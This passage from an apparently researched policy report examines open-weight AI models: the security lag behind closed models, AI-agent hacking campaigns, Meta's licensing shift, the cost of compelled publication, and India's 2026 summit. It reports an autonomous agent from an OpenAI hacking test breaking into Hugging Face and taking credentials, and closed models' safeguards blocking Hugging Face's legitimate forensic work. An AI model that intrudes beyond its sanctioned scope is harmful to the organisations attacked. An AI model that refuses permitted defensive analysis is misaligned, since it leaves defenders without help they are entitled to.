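All three estimates put the lag at well under a year, but it is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI's figure has fallen from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's general figure has risen slightly from three months for the period up to October 2025. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) took the British result to mean that the gap between the "controllable frontier" and openly available models is closing. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. Epoch AI's later figure gives his reading little support.

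This lag limits what one company can achieve by keeping its weights private. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 as a closed model in February 2026. By June anyone could download a model that was about as good at short hacking tasks, so keeping Opus 4.6 closed delayed open access to that level of ability by about four months. A government that persuades a single developer to withhold a model can expect a similar delay.

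The delay is still useful if organisations with access to the strongest closed models use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers have an unrestricted model of the same strength. But repairs take time to reach users. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could use the published security fixes for the Firefox browser to locate the flaws and build working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

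The lag also depends on a few companies, mostly Chinese, continuing to publish strong models. Alibaba launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen series without the weights, according to Ding and Anderson. If others do the same, withholding a model elsewhere will have more effect. Open developers may not always be able to catch up, either. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen, and UK AISI warned in its July study that the measured lag does not predict whether open models will repeat them.

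### Attackers and defenders in 2026

On 17 October 2026 Vapor Panda, a hacking group that the security company CrowdStrike links to China, began using a program called ARTEX to direct attacks. ARTEX connects a language model, in this case mostly a DeepSeek model, to hacking tools and divides the work of planning and carrying out an intrusion among several AI agents. Over 11 days the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American defence companies, in at least 14 countries. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had broken into nine of them, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

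The agents added scale more than new techniques. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's conclusion that one operator could probably use more methods against more targets at once than would be feasible by hand. A person still chose the targets and stepped in at decision points. Against a Greek government body, the agents relied on keys from a 2022 file. The organisation had probably never replaced those keys, and doing so would have blocked that route whatever model the attackers used.

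It is less clear how much the attackers gained from DeepSeek's open weights. DeepSeek also sells access to its models online, and the published accounts don't establish whether Vapor Panda ran a downloaded copy. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can also work with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. ARTEX itself shows more clearly that an open release is hard to reverse. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies continue to circulate.

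The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5, which has studied why hackers choose DeepSeek, found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI. It could not always identify the model, and other causes may have contributed. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* attributes DeepSeek's popularity to its performance, low running cost, weak safeguards and easy customisation. Having the weights makes it much easier to customise a model freely, but a closed service could also be cheap and have weak safeguards. TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3 by August and thought the model too expensive for hackers to run.

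Attackers have also used closed models. NDTV reports that a seller of hacking software used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank, and that another group used Anthropic's Claude Code inside a Taiwanese company. TeamT5's chief analyst said that Western models are in high demand among hackers, but that the models' safeguards take much more effort to bypass.

The best evidence for the defensive value of open models comes from Hugging Face, the main website for publishing them. In July 2026 its staff discovered an intrusion into part of the company's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole attack and gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials.

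To find out what had happened, Hugging Face had to analyse large numbers of real attack commands. Its staff first sent them to leading closed models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, according to the company's disclosure, quoted in The Stack. They then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, running on Hugging Face's own computers. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, told Fortune (2026), "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." His company's business depends on open models, but the problem he described was real.

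OpenAI acknowledged that the attack came from its own internal test of a model's hacking ability, which it ran without the filters it uses in its public services. Keeping the model's weights private had not contained it, and safeguards on other closed models then hindered the victim. The programmer Simon Willison calls this the strongest case yet that uneven access to models harms software security (Willison).

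Closed developers could solve part of this problem by approving defenders in advance. Anthropic already gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. But a small hospital is unlikely to be among them, and it would have to apply before it knew it needed help. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 immediately. The model was good enough despite being several months behind the best closed ones, so the case supports keeping capable open models available, though it does not show that defenders need the weights of the strongest models.

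### Whether safeguards can survive a release

Publishing a model would be much less risky if its safeguards could withstand tampering, but at present people with the weights can often remove those safeguards easily. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues against restricting open models but accepts this point, and cites UK AISI's finding that existing protection against tampering is insufficient.

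Filtering the training data is one alternative to teaching a model to refuse, since no one can simply unlock dangerous knowledge that the model never learned. OpenAI tried a mild version with gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous biological material and roughly halving its use of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without these cuts to its biology data. The two did about equally well on biology tests, so the cuts had little measurable effect.

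This does not rule out stricter filtering, since OpenAI left much of the biology data in. Wallace and colleagues also cite *Deep ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and others, whose full title makes the more hopeful claim that filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. But an attacker with enough money and expertise can try to teach a model the missing material. Wallace and colleagues say their own test did not cover this.

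Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out than knowledge of biological weapons, because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers to repair flaws. Tencent and Moonshot nevertheless claim to have cut offensive abilities from their latest models, and Ding and Anderson report that recent Chinese models have also improved at defense. They quote Xiaojian Li, the founder of a Chinese AI safety firm, who considers removing offensive material from training cost-effective but "not perfect". Ding and Anderson give no measurements of how much ability these changes removed or how easily an attacker could restore it.

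Gomes would put controls in the hardware instead, with chips that can prove what they are running and limit unapproved work. These controls could cover models people have already downloaded, but only when they run on new chips, and would need agreement among many countries. A ministry deciding on a release now should assume the safeguards will not last.

### What marginal risk implies for compelled publication

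Supporters of publication argue that withholding one model does little when a similar one is already available, or soon will be. Gomes adds that restrictions can push users towards unsupervised copies and foreign suppliers. Much of his evidence concerns smuggled chips and office workers who use forbidden chatbots, so it is better evidence that people evade restrictions than that evasion makes the world less safe. His argument is strongest for countries that cannot train their own models and would lose the most if open ones disappeared.

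Opponents reply that a few months of preparation are worth having, because a defender has to stop every attack while an attacker needs to succeed only once. They also point out that small increases in risk add up, which is why OpenAI's researchers, in their paper on gpt-oss, advised developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well.

Both sides mostly argue about releases that companies have chosen to make, but a government that compelled publication would presumably want the best models, which companies keep closed. OpenAI could call the marginal risk of gpt-oss small partly because it published a model weaker than its best. If a court had ordered a leading American developer to publish its strongest model in July 2026, the best freely available model would have reached about step 28 of the simulated attack instead of step 17, and would have gained full control through a V8 flaw about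 half the time instead of never. The order would also have ended defenders' head start.

The same lag would limit the public benefit of such an order. If open models catch up within four to seven months, a hospital will be able to download a comparable model by then without any order. The order would give the hospital access only about half a year sooner, when the security risk was highest. A government could instead order publication only after open rivals had caught up. That would be much safer, but by then the hospital would have little use for the published model.

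Publishing small, specialised models adds almost nothing to what an attacker can do. The AI weather models behind India's monsoon forecasts cannot write an attack on a browser, and neither can a model that identifies crop diseases from photographs. The objections to compelling the release of such models are about property and investment, which a government can weigh against the benefit to farmers.

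But a law could not safely rely on a label such as "medical". Some medical chatbots are general language models with extra training and may keep the general model's other abilities. A small model that designs proteins may still raise concerns about biological weapons. A limit on size would not work for long either, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the best models from a year or less before. A duty to publish should depend on tests of what a model can do after an attacker has modified it. OpenAI tried to establish this for gpt-oss, but someone other than the developer should run the tests. If a model fails, the government can still seek a confidential licence or cheaper access through an API.

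## The commercial cost: Meta's move from open to closed models

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up being its only seller. Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, published the weights of its Llama models for several years, but withheld those of the new flagship model it launched in April 2026. It has since published some models again, but keeps its most advanced one closed.

### From Llama to Muse Spark Open

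Meta announced Llama in February 2023. It shared the code but gave the weights only to researchers and officials whose applications it approved. Someone leaked the weights within a week. Meta at first tried to get the copies taken down, but in July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download (Björkegren 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). By 2024 the company counted nearly 350 million downloads.

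In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company needed to be careful about what it open-sourced because of the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people (Nolan, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, 2025). Meta also had a commercial problem, as Llama had received a "middling reaction" from users and in independent rankings, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

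Muse Spark, which replaced Llama as Meta's main model on 8 April 2026, was closed. Meta used it in its own assistant and offered API access only to selected partners. Fortune (2026) called the model "even more proprietary" than those that rivals sell. Meta said it hoped to open future versions.

On 10 August Meta published the 30 billion weights of the Muse Glimmer model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Simon Willison called this "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old" (Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*). The same day, in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argued that AI is most dangerous when a few companies or governments control it, and promised to resume releasing "some" open models now that Meta's new AI laboratory was running. He also said Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases.

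Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. It has 816 billion weights and runs on two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta gave it extra safety training and says it met the company's own thresholds for release. But Meta did not open Muse Wonder, a more advanced model. Alexandr Wang, who leads the company's AI work, said Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons (TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

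The licence for Muse Spark Open is also narrower than Glimmer's. A company needs a separate agreement with Meta to sell access to the model if it and its affiliates had more than $20 million in revenue over the past 12 months, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. On this description, a hospital could run the model for its own doctors without such an agreement, but if it rented the model from a large cloud company, it would depend on that company's agreement with Meta.

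### Why companies open models and why they stop

A free model attracts developers, who build tools around it and find its faults. Llama became the basis for thousands of applications and research projects, according to The Next Web (2026). Releasing a free model may also help a company recruit researchers, since many want others to see and use their work.

Releasing open models can pay for itself if a company makes its money elsewhere. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and better AI can make its apps more attractive. When AI gets cheaper for everyone, Meta's costs fall, while companies that sell access to models lose income. Björkegren cites two studies that found open-weight models available for 70–90% less than closed models of similar ability, which gives a rough idea of how much pressure a free model can put on a rival's prices.

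A company has less reason to release its models openly once it wants to sell access to them. By 2026 Meta was giving priority to models that it could keep proprietary and charge for, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. Meta was also behind its competitors, and The Next Web argues that a company trying to catch up must keep its technical improvements from its rivals. Zuckerberg's essay partly supports this argument. He writes that AI companies copy innovations within months, and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable".

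Other companies can also sell a published model, and they can undercut its developer because they pay nothing for its training. Open-source software companies such as MongoDB and Elastic have faced this problem since 2018 and changed their licences to stop cloud companies from selling their products without paying them. Chinese AI developers are now doing the same, according to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (roughly, "Open-source models no longer want everyone to use them for free", 2026).

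Kimi K3's licence, for example, sets a threshold of $20 million in annual revenue for companies that sell access to models and exempts internal use. Alibaba set the threshold for Qwen3.8-Max at $50 million and extended it to companies that use the model in coding and office assistants, which would compete with Alibaba's own. Alibaba left a much smaller Qwen model under Apache 2.0. Moonshot is reportedly asking for up to 30% of what cloud companies earn from Kimi K3, but Huxiu concludes that such licences have so far led to more negotiation than income. Alibaba has since withheld the weights of its latest flagship model.

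Meta has both security and commercial reasons to keep Muse Wonder closed, so that decision does not show which mattered more. The revenue threshold for Muse Spark Open is better evidence of a commercial motive, because it stops large cloud companies from selling the model without paying Meta but does not stop criminals from using it. Fortune (2026) reports that critics also saw a self-serving message in Zuckerberg's essay, though one of them, Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, agreed that open-source AI is important.

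### Distillation

Closing a model makes distillation harder but does not prevent it. An imitator can still collect answers through an API and train on them, but the provider can block suspicious accounts. The imitator also learns less from each question than it would with the weights, which would let it see the probability of every possible next piece of text and not just the answer.

Distillation is a normal technique when a company uses it on its own models. Meta made Muse Glimmer by distilling a larger Muse model, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The disputes are about companies that distill a competitor's models without permission. Fortune reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek of this in 2026, and that the Trump administration promised to crack down on Chinese companies that use distillation to copy American models.

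Zuckerberg replied in his essay that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and that the United States cannot lead in open models if it restricts its own developers. This position serves his interests, since a company that is catching up gains more from distillation than the leader does. But AI companies train their own models on text that other people wrote, often without asking, so they can't easily justify forbidding others to learn from a model's answers.

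The Decoder's suspicion about Kimi K3 rests on the gap between the model and its American rivals in government tests. This is weak evidence, because a shortage of computing power could produce the same gap. Records of the requests would be stronger evidence, but the company whose model was copied usually holds them, and outsiders cannot easily check its account. Washington still has to decide what to do about the published weights. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source models*, describes an argument in Silicon Valley over banning such models. Zuckerberg opposes such restrictions, although Meta competes with the Chinese developers.

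### How bond markets moved around releases

Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, looked for signs that investors expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently. He studied 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. He tracked the yields on long-term US government bonds (the annual return investors receive for lending to the government) from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after.

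Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. Across all releases, the change was close to zero. Corporate bonds moved similarly. The difference depended more on whether a model was open than on its performance or whether a Chinese company had made it.

It is hard to say why. In theory, long-term interest rates rise when people expect to be much richer, because they have less reason to save, and also when they expect a catastrophe. Björkegren suggests that investors may instead be thinking about who will profit from AI, or that open models may lead more firms to borrow money for their own computers. The releases could also have coincided with other news. The 47 release windows each covered 31 trading days and fell within less than three years, so an average day was in about two of them. Björkegren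 used a regression to separate the effects of overlapping releases, but it assumes that those effects add together. In some tests, the rise around open releases was also hard to distinguish from the general trend.

The study does not measure what a developer loses by publishing a model. Share prices would be a closer measure of that loss. Björkegren found hints that American technology companies closely tied to AI had lower stock returns around open releases, but these results were too noisy to rely on.

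### An illustrative example: what a duty to publish costs

The commercial cost of a duty to publish a model's weights depends mainly on when the developer must publish them. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and sells for 24 months before a newer one replaces it. While the model is closed and has no open competitor, the developer earns $40 million a month after paying for the computers that run it. Once the weights are public, other companies can host the model too, and competition cuts that to $8 million a month.

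In a second version of the example, open rivals catch up after six months, in line with the lag of four to seven months in UK AISI's hacking tests. Some customers then leave, and a model that is still closed earns $20 million a month. All the figures in the example are assumptions.

| Publication | Profit or loss without open rivals | Profit or loss if open rivals catch up after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
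| Immediately | –$308 million | –$308 million |
| After 6 months | –$116 million | –$116 million |
| After 18 months | +$268 million | +$28 million |
| Never | +$460 million | +$100 million |

If the developer publishes after six months, for instance, it earns $40 million a month for those six months and $8 million a month for the next 18. The total is $384 million, $116 million less than the training cost.

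A duty to publish costs a developer less when it has open rivals. Publishing after six months, rather than never, costs it $576 million without open rivals and $216 million with them. Defenders of compulsion could reasonably say that the company would have lost much of this income anyway. However, the rivals also leave the developer with less profit to absorb the loss. To break even, it needs to wait about ten months before publishing if it has no open rivals, and nearly 16 months if it does.

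The results depend heavily on the margin that survives publication. If that were $20 million a month instead of $8 million, publishing after six months would bring a profit of $100 million. Some developers may keep a higher margin because they can run their own models more cheaply than anyone else. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, makes this claim, according to leaked notes of an investor meeting quoted by Huxiu. DeepSeek raised its peak API price for output from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens on the same day in August 2026 that it published new weights under a permissive licence.

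The example leaves out the benefits of adoption and the help that competitors get from published weights when they build their next models. It also leaves out interest, which would make early publication somewhat more costly because early income is worth more than late income.

### Whether compulsion would reduce investment

An order to publish an existing model cannot change what its developer has already spent on training. But other companies would notice the order. A developer that expected to have to publish its model after six months would lose money in both versions of the example, so it would have no commercial reason to train the model. Or it might train the model and keep it for internal use, where a duty on commercial products would not apply. In his essay, Zuckerberg describes laboratories keeping powerful models for themselves as the most dangerous scenario.

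Chinese developers provide some evidence that publication and investment are compatible. Z.AI has released its main models under a permissive licence since GLM-4.5. In 2025 it earned nearly three quarters of its revenue from installing models on customers' own computers, and when it raised its API prices by 83% in early 2026, use of the API still grew by 400%, according to Huxiu. But these companies chose which models to publish, and several have tightened their terms, so their experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a company that had to publish its best model on a date set by law.

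A government could delay the duty to publish, and scheduled releases have also come up in American proposals. But in the version with rivals, the developer breaks even only if it can wait almost ten months after open models have caught up, and by then publication would add little for the public. A delay is more useful where no open rival is likely to appear, as with a model for a rare disease.

The state could also pay the developer to publish the weights. In the version with rivals, it would need $216 million to fully compensate the developer for publication after six months, which is a lot for one country to spend on a benefit that goes to the whole world. A confidential licence for its own public hospitals should cost much less, because the developer could keep selling to everyone else.

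Without payment, most countries would have too little leverage to make a developer publish its weights. Publishing the weights reduces the developer's income everywhere, while leaving a country costs it only the income from that country. In the version with rivals, the developer would do better to leave a market at the start than to publish after six months, unless that market supplied more than 36% of its total margin.

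Governments can more easily ask companies to open small and specialised models, because these usually cost less to train and often earn little on their own. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Muse Glimmer runs on a computer with a single graphics card. Meta gave it away on far more generous terms than its larger model. A ministry that needs a model for crop disease or clinical notes could pay a developer to make one of this size and require the weights in the contract.

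## The New Delhi summit of 2026: an appeal without an obligation

India hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and used it to call on developers to share the technology. India did not offer to pay for models or threaten to order their release. Governments endorsed a declaration and leading companies signed a separate set of commitments, but neither document requires anyone to publish a model's weights.

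### What India asked for

In his speech on 19 February, Prime Minister Narendra Modi criticised countries and companies that treat AI as a strategic asset and develop it "confidentially". He argued that AI will benefit the world only when developers share it, and that open code would let millions of young people make it better and safer. According to The Indian Express' *PM Modi calls for openness, slams countries and firms developing AI ‘confidentially’* (2026), he also called for a collective resolve to develop AI as a "global common good". The heads of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all keep their strongest models closed, attended the summit.

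Open code would not be enough for a hospital that wants to run a model itself, because it would also need the weights.

The Indian government linked its appeal to public services. It planned to publish casebooks of working AI projects in health, education, agriculture and other fields, so that officials elsewhere could learn from them (Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit begins*). The organisers argued that a few countries and companies hold most of the world's AI resources, and that this limits the development of systems suited to other languages and cultures.

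Saurabh Garg, the senior civil servant at India's statistics ministry, chaired the summit's working group on access to AI resources. He wanted more specialised models, which need less power and infrastructure than large language models. This is probably the easiest request for companies to grant.

Garg was more cautious about sharing data. Business Standard's *Mospi secy seeks federated global AI infra with citizens as co-creators* (2026) reports that he wanted data to stay with those who generate it, and any sharing across borders to have technical safeguards. That is sensible for medical records. But a developer could fairly point out that India was therefore asking developers to give up more control over their models than it would give up over its own data.

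### What governments signed

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers of the declaration: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. They include the United States, China and Russia. The United States and the United Kingdom had refused to sign the statement from the previous summit, in Paris.

The declaration mentions open source in only one sentence, where the endorsers state that "open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate", can help AI systems spread and help others copy and adapt them. No government promises to do anything about this.

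The sentence also covers much less than Modi's speech did. An application is the software that people use, and it can be open source while the model behind it stays closed. Penda Health could publish all the code of its tool for clinicians, and every request would still go to OpenAI. A cheap API could also count as an "accessible approach". The words "where appropriate" let each government decide when openness is suitable, so a government could endorse the sentence and still restrict the release of weights.

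Diplomats had settled this wording before Modi spoke. A draft dated 10 February, which the secretariat of the Council of the EU circulated to member states, contains the same sentence (Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026)). India may have sought something stronger in earlier negotiations, but when Modi appealed for openness, his government was about to adopt a text that did not require it.

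In the declaration, the endorsers also "take note" of two initiatives from the summit, the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI and the Global AI Impact Commons. In United Nations resolutions this phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval, and it is reasonable to read it the same way here. The endorsers "recognize" the development of the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and benchmarks for making AI systems trustworthy, which is slightly more favorable language. They describe all three as voluntary.

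Press coverage sometimes made the result sound firmer than it was. The Indian Express' *India AI Impact Summit* reported that the signatories had agreed to the Charter and would promote access to AI resources under it. The article also warned that carrying out the declaration will be the real challenge, because every endorsement is voluntary. But only 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the Charter itself, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026).

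### The Charter and the Commons

Garg's working group of more than 30 countries and several international organisations produced the Charter. It is a voluntary framework for promoting access to "foundational AI resources", supporting local innovation and strengthening each country's AI industry. The group listed four such resources: compute, data, models and talent.

The group also proposed a platform called MAITRI, which means "friendship" in Hindi. Countries, companies and charities could contribute any of the four resources to it, so a developer could in principle offer a model's weights to public hospitals through it. But contributions would be voluntary, and the platform was still at an early stage months after the summit. According to the notes for a May podcast, *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026), Garg thought the real work was only beginning.

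The Global AI Impact Commons came from a different working group, on economic growth and social good. Despite its name, it is mainly a collection of accounts of successful AI projects. Each entry follows a standard format and lists the project's results, its partners and the money, technology and staff it needed. According to its entry, Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms, succeeded partly because it needs only modest resources and partly because India shares a legal tradition with several African countries, where the tool is now being piloted.

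Such details can be more useful to a ministry than a download link. The teachers in the Nigerian trial and the coaching at Penda were important to those programmes, and another country would need to know about them before copying either one. But a repository of successes cannot show how often similar projects fail. A trial with an unclear result, like Penda's, would be easy to leave out. Singh and colleagues therefore suggest adding failed projects.

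Carnegie India also warns that the Commons will become unreliable without continuous editing, a permanent institution and stable funding. Its warnings are more persuasive than its praise because it helped to build the Commons.

### What companies promised

On the day of Modi's speech, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, presented the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Thirteen developers signed them, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Four Indian developers took part: Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket (IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the commitments as voluntary agreements.

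The developers promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their models, to help governments plan for changes in work and education. They also promised to test their models more thoroughly in languages and cultures that AI developers have neglected, but neither promise involves releasing weights.

Mint's *India pitches inclusive AI roadmap to the world* reports that signatories of the first promise should publish the statistics before the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, so it is too early to call the promise broken. It may not change much, though, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already published such studies in 2025. Small Indian companies may find it hardest to comply. Abhivardhan, president of an Indian industry forum on AI and law, told Mint that they lack the engineering resources to prepare the data.

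The second promise could matter more to a clinic or school. A health ministry needs to know about failures like Meditron's in Kinyarwanda before it chooses a model. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) credits years of research and advocacy for getting multilingual testing into the commitments. However, a company can test its model in a language, find that it does badly, and decide that the market is too small to justify improving it. If the ministry had the weights, it could at least try to improve the model.

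After the summit, Meta kept Muse Spark closed and later made some open releases. Neither choice broke or fulfilled any commitment it had signed in New Delhi, because those commitments have little to do with openness.

| Document or initiative | Who signed or endorsed it | What it offers a public service |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 90 countries and 2 international organisations | A general statement that open-source applications can help |
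| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | 25 countries and international organisations | Possible sharing of compute, data, models and talent |
| Global AI Impact Commons | Endorsers of the declaration only "take note" of it | Accounts of projects that it could copy |
| Frontier AI Impact Commitments | 13 AI developers | Usage statistics and more language testing |

### Why India could not get more

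The United States made a different offer in New Delhi. The day before Modi spoke, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said that Washington expected its allies, including India, to build their AI services on American technology. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, presented American products as a route to "strategic autonomy". According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), the American AI Exports Program would let partners build on American chips, cloud services and models while keeping sensitive data within their borders. American development and export banks would help pay for it.

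This would keep patients' data in the country, which is one of the main reasons for wanting the weights. It would do less for a government that fears losing access, because it would still depend on American suppliers for almost everything else.

Kratsios also said that the United States "totally reject[s]" global governance of AI. Brookings suggests that Washington was able to endorse the declaration because it refers to voluntary and non-binding cooperation. If so, the United States would probably not have signed a declaration that included a duty to open models. A stronger text with fewer signatories would have had little effect without the United States, where most of the leading closed developers are based.

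Companies could share India's goal of wider access without opening their models. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said at the summit that AI must work as well in every language as it does in English, and called for investment in data and measurement. Even Meta, which publicly argues for open models, keeps its most advanced model closed.

Civil-society critics thought the summit had asked for too little. Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, pointed to hotel rooms at $6,000 a night as a sign that power and profit would come first. Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, welcomed the attention to open source but found no concrete commitments behind it. They fear that poorer countries will put money and work into shared data and software that large AI companies will use for free in closed products. In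 their view, openness needs public funding and rules that give contributors a say and a share of the benefits.

Chandrasekhar and Ávila also contrast the declaration with recent trade agreements, including one between India and the United States, which they say contain stricter protection for trade secrets. These provisions could matter more than anything in the declaration, because a government that has promised to protect trade secrets may find it harder to order a company to publish its weights. Much would depend on the exceptions in each agreement, which Chandrasekhar and Ávila do not examine.

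### India's planned AI law

India could still turn its appeal into a legal duty, but until recently it had little interest in regulating AI developers. Its November 2025 guidelines relied largely on industry self-regulation, according to *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing* (Sinha, 2025).

On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw announced that the "time has come for AI regulation" and promised a consultation paper within a month, covering safety, humanity, skilling, inclusivity and harms (Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*). On 25 November the IT ministry's senior civil servant said the paper was in its "final stages" (Asianet Newsable's *MeitY Secretary Confirms Government AI Regulation Papers Coming Soon*). On 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported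 that the ministry had put it off.

NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute* says officials' plans include support for AI developers, new provisions where existing laws fall short, rules on liability for harm, and standards for testing. The support may involve compute and intellectual property rights. NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* cites unnamed sources as saying that the government was also considering separate safety requirements for the most powerful models. None of these accounts mentions a duty to share models. "Inclusivity" could conceivably lead to one, but the reported plans are mostly about making models safer.

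Even if the paper is published quickly, a law would not follow soon. The ministry still has to circulate the paper to other ministries and then consult the public, possibly for 60 days, before it drafts legislation.

Meanwhile India is looking to existing open-source and open-weight models that it can run at home, according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*. In October the IT ministry's senior civil servant warned that closed models could send Indian data abroad and train on it, though he still wanted a "judicious mix" of measures. The government is also funding Indian developers to build their own models.

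### Power, results and benefit

India brought governments and companies to New Delhi but did not try to impose obligations on them. It could pass a law requiring companies that do business in India to publish their model weights. But a foreign developer could respond by leaving, and few leading developers are likely to earn enough in India to make staying worthwhile.

The government has more leverage as a customer. It plans to draw up a list of AI models approved for official use, according to Hindustan Times. It could require developers with models on that list to let public hospitals run a model on their own servers under a confidential licence. A company that refused would lose government business but could still sell to everyone else, so it would have less reason to leave the country.

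India obtained no weights, licence or discount from the summit's declaration, Charter or company commitments. The commitments do show that developers will sign a specific promise with a date. India could have used the same format to ask for something more useful to public services, such as the weights of one small model for crop disease.

There is no evidence yet that patients, pupils or farmers are better off because of the summit. The projects in the Commons had produced results before the Commons collected them. To show a benefit, a government would have to adopt a project because the Commons listed it, then measure what changed. India's strongest case for open weights, the monsoon forecasts, dates from the year before the summit.

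## India and South Korea: public computing power in return for openness

Companies were free to ignore India's appeal in New Delhi. A government that helps pay for a model can go further by setting binding terms in a contract with the developer. India and South Korea have offered AI developers subsidised computing power. India's published terms gave the government a right to use the models but did not require developers to publish them, while South Korea favoured teams that planned to publish.

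A government needs no new power to compel companies in order to attach conditions to funding. It announces what it will fund and what it wants in return, developers apply, and the winners sign agreements under ordinary contract law. If the state pays in instalments, it can stop paying a developer that breaks the agreement, and it may also be able to reclaim money or sue. But its leverage is limited by the value of the support. A developer with plenty of private money can decline to apply, and one that has received the last instalment has less reason to cooperate.

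### What India asked for

The IndiaAI Mission is a five-year government programme with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion). In January 2025 it invited proposals for foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. A press release from the IT ministry (MeitY), *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), lists the team, technical approach, timetable, proposed uses, ethics, scalability and finances as criteria for choosing between applicants, but not openness.

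Under the terms reprinted in the newspaper Janmabhumi, the developer would keep the intellectual property in its model, and the government would get a perpetual licence for public use. The Mission would first provide grants or computing credits as the developer reached agreed milestones. Later it might invest more money in exchange for shares, if both sides agreed. Abhishek Singh, the official in charge of the Mission, said that developers would make money from the models but that the government would "retain full autonomy to use it for public good" (Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*).

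India was therefore asking for a licence for the state. That could serve public hospitals well, but it would not help a private clinic, a university or a start-up. The published terms also leave open whether the government receives a copy of the weights or only access to the developer's service, and whether the licence covers later versions.

India could probably have made publication a condition of support and still had plenty of applicants to choose from. The Mission had received 506 proposals by the end of April 2025 and had chosen only a handful of developers by the end of May.

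### What Sarvam received

In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build the first of these models. The company got six months' use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips used to train most AI models).

Reports differ on what this support was worth. Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs* (2025) gives a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore, about $11 million. *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), from the government's press office, PIB, gives ₹246.72 crore. According to the website veda.ng, which cites Indian press reports, the larger figure is the full bill for the computing and the smaller one is the subsidy. The subsidy is 40% of the bill, the most the Mission had said it would normally pay.

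The government's price list supports this explanation. The lowest bid for the H100 SXM was ₹139 an hour on a six-month booking. At that price, 4,096 of them would cost ₹246 crore for 180 days.

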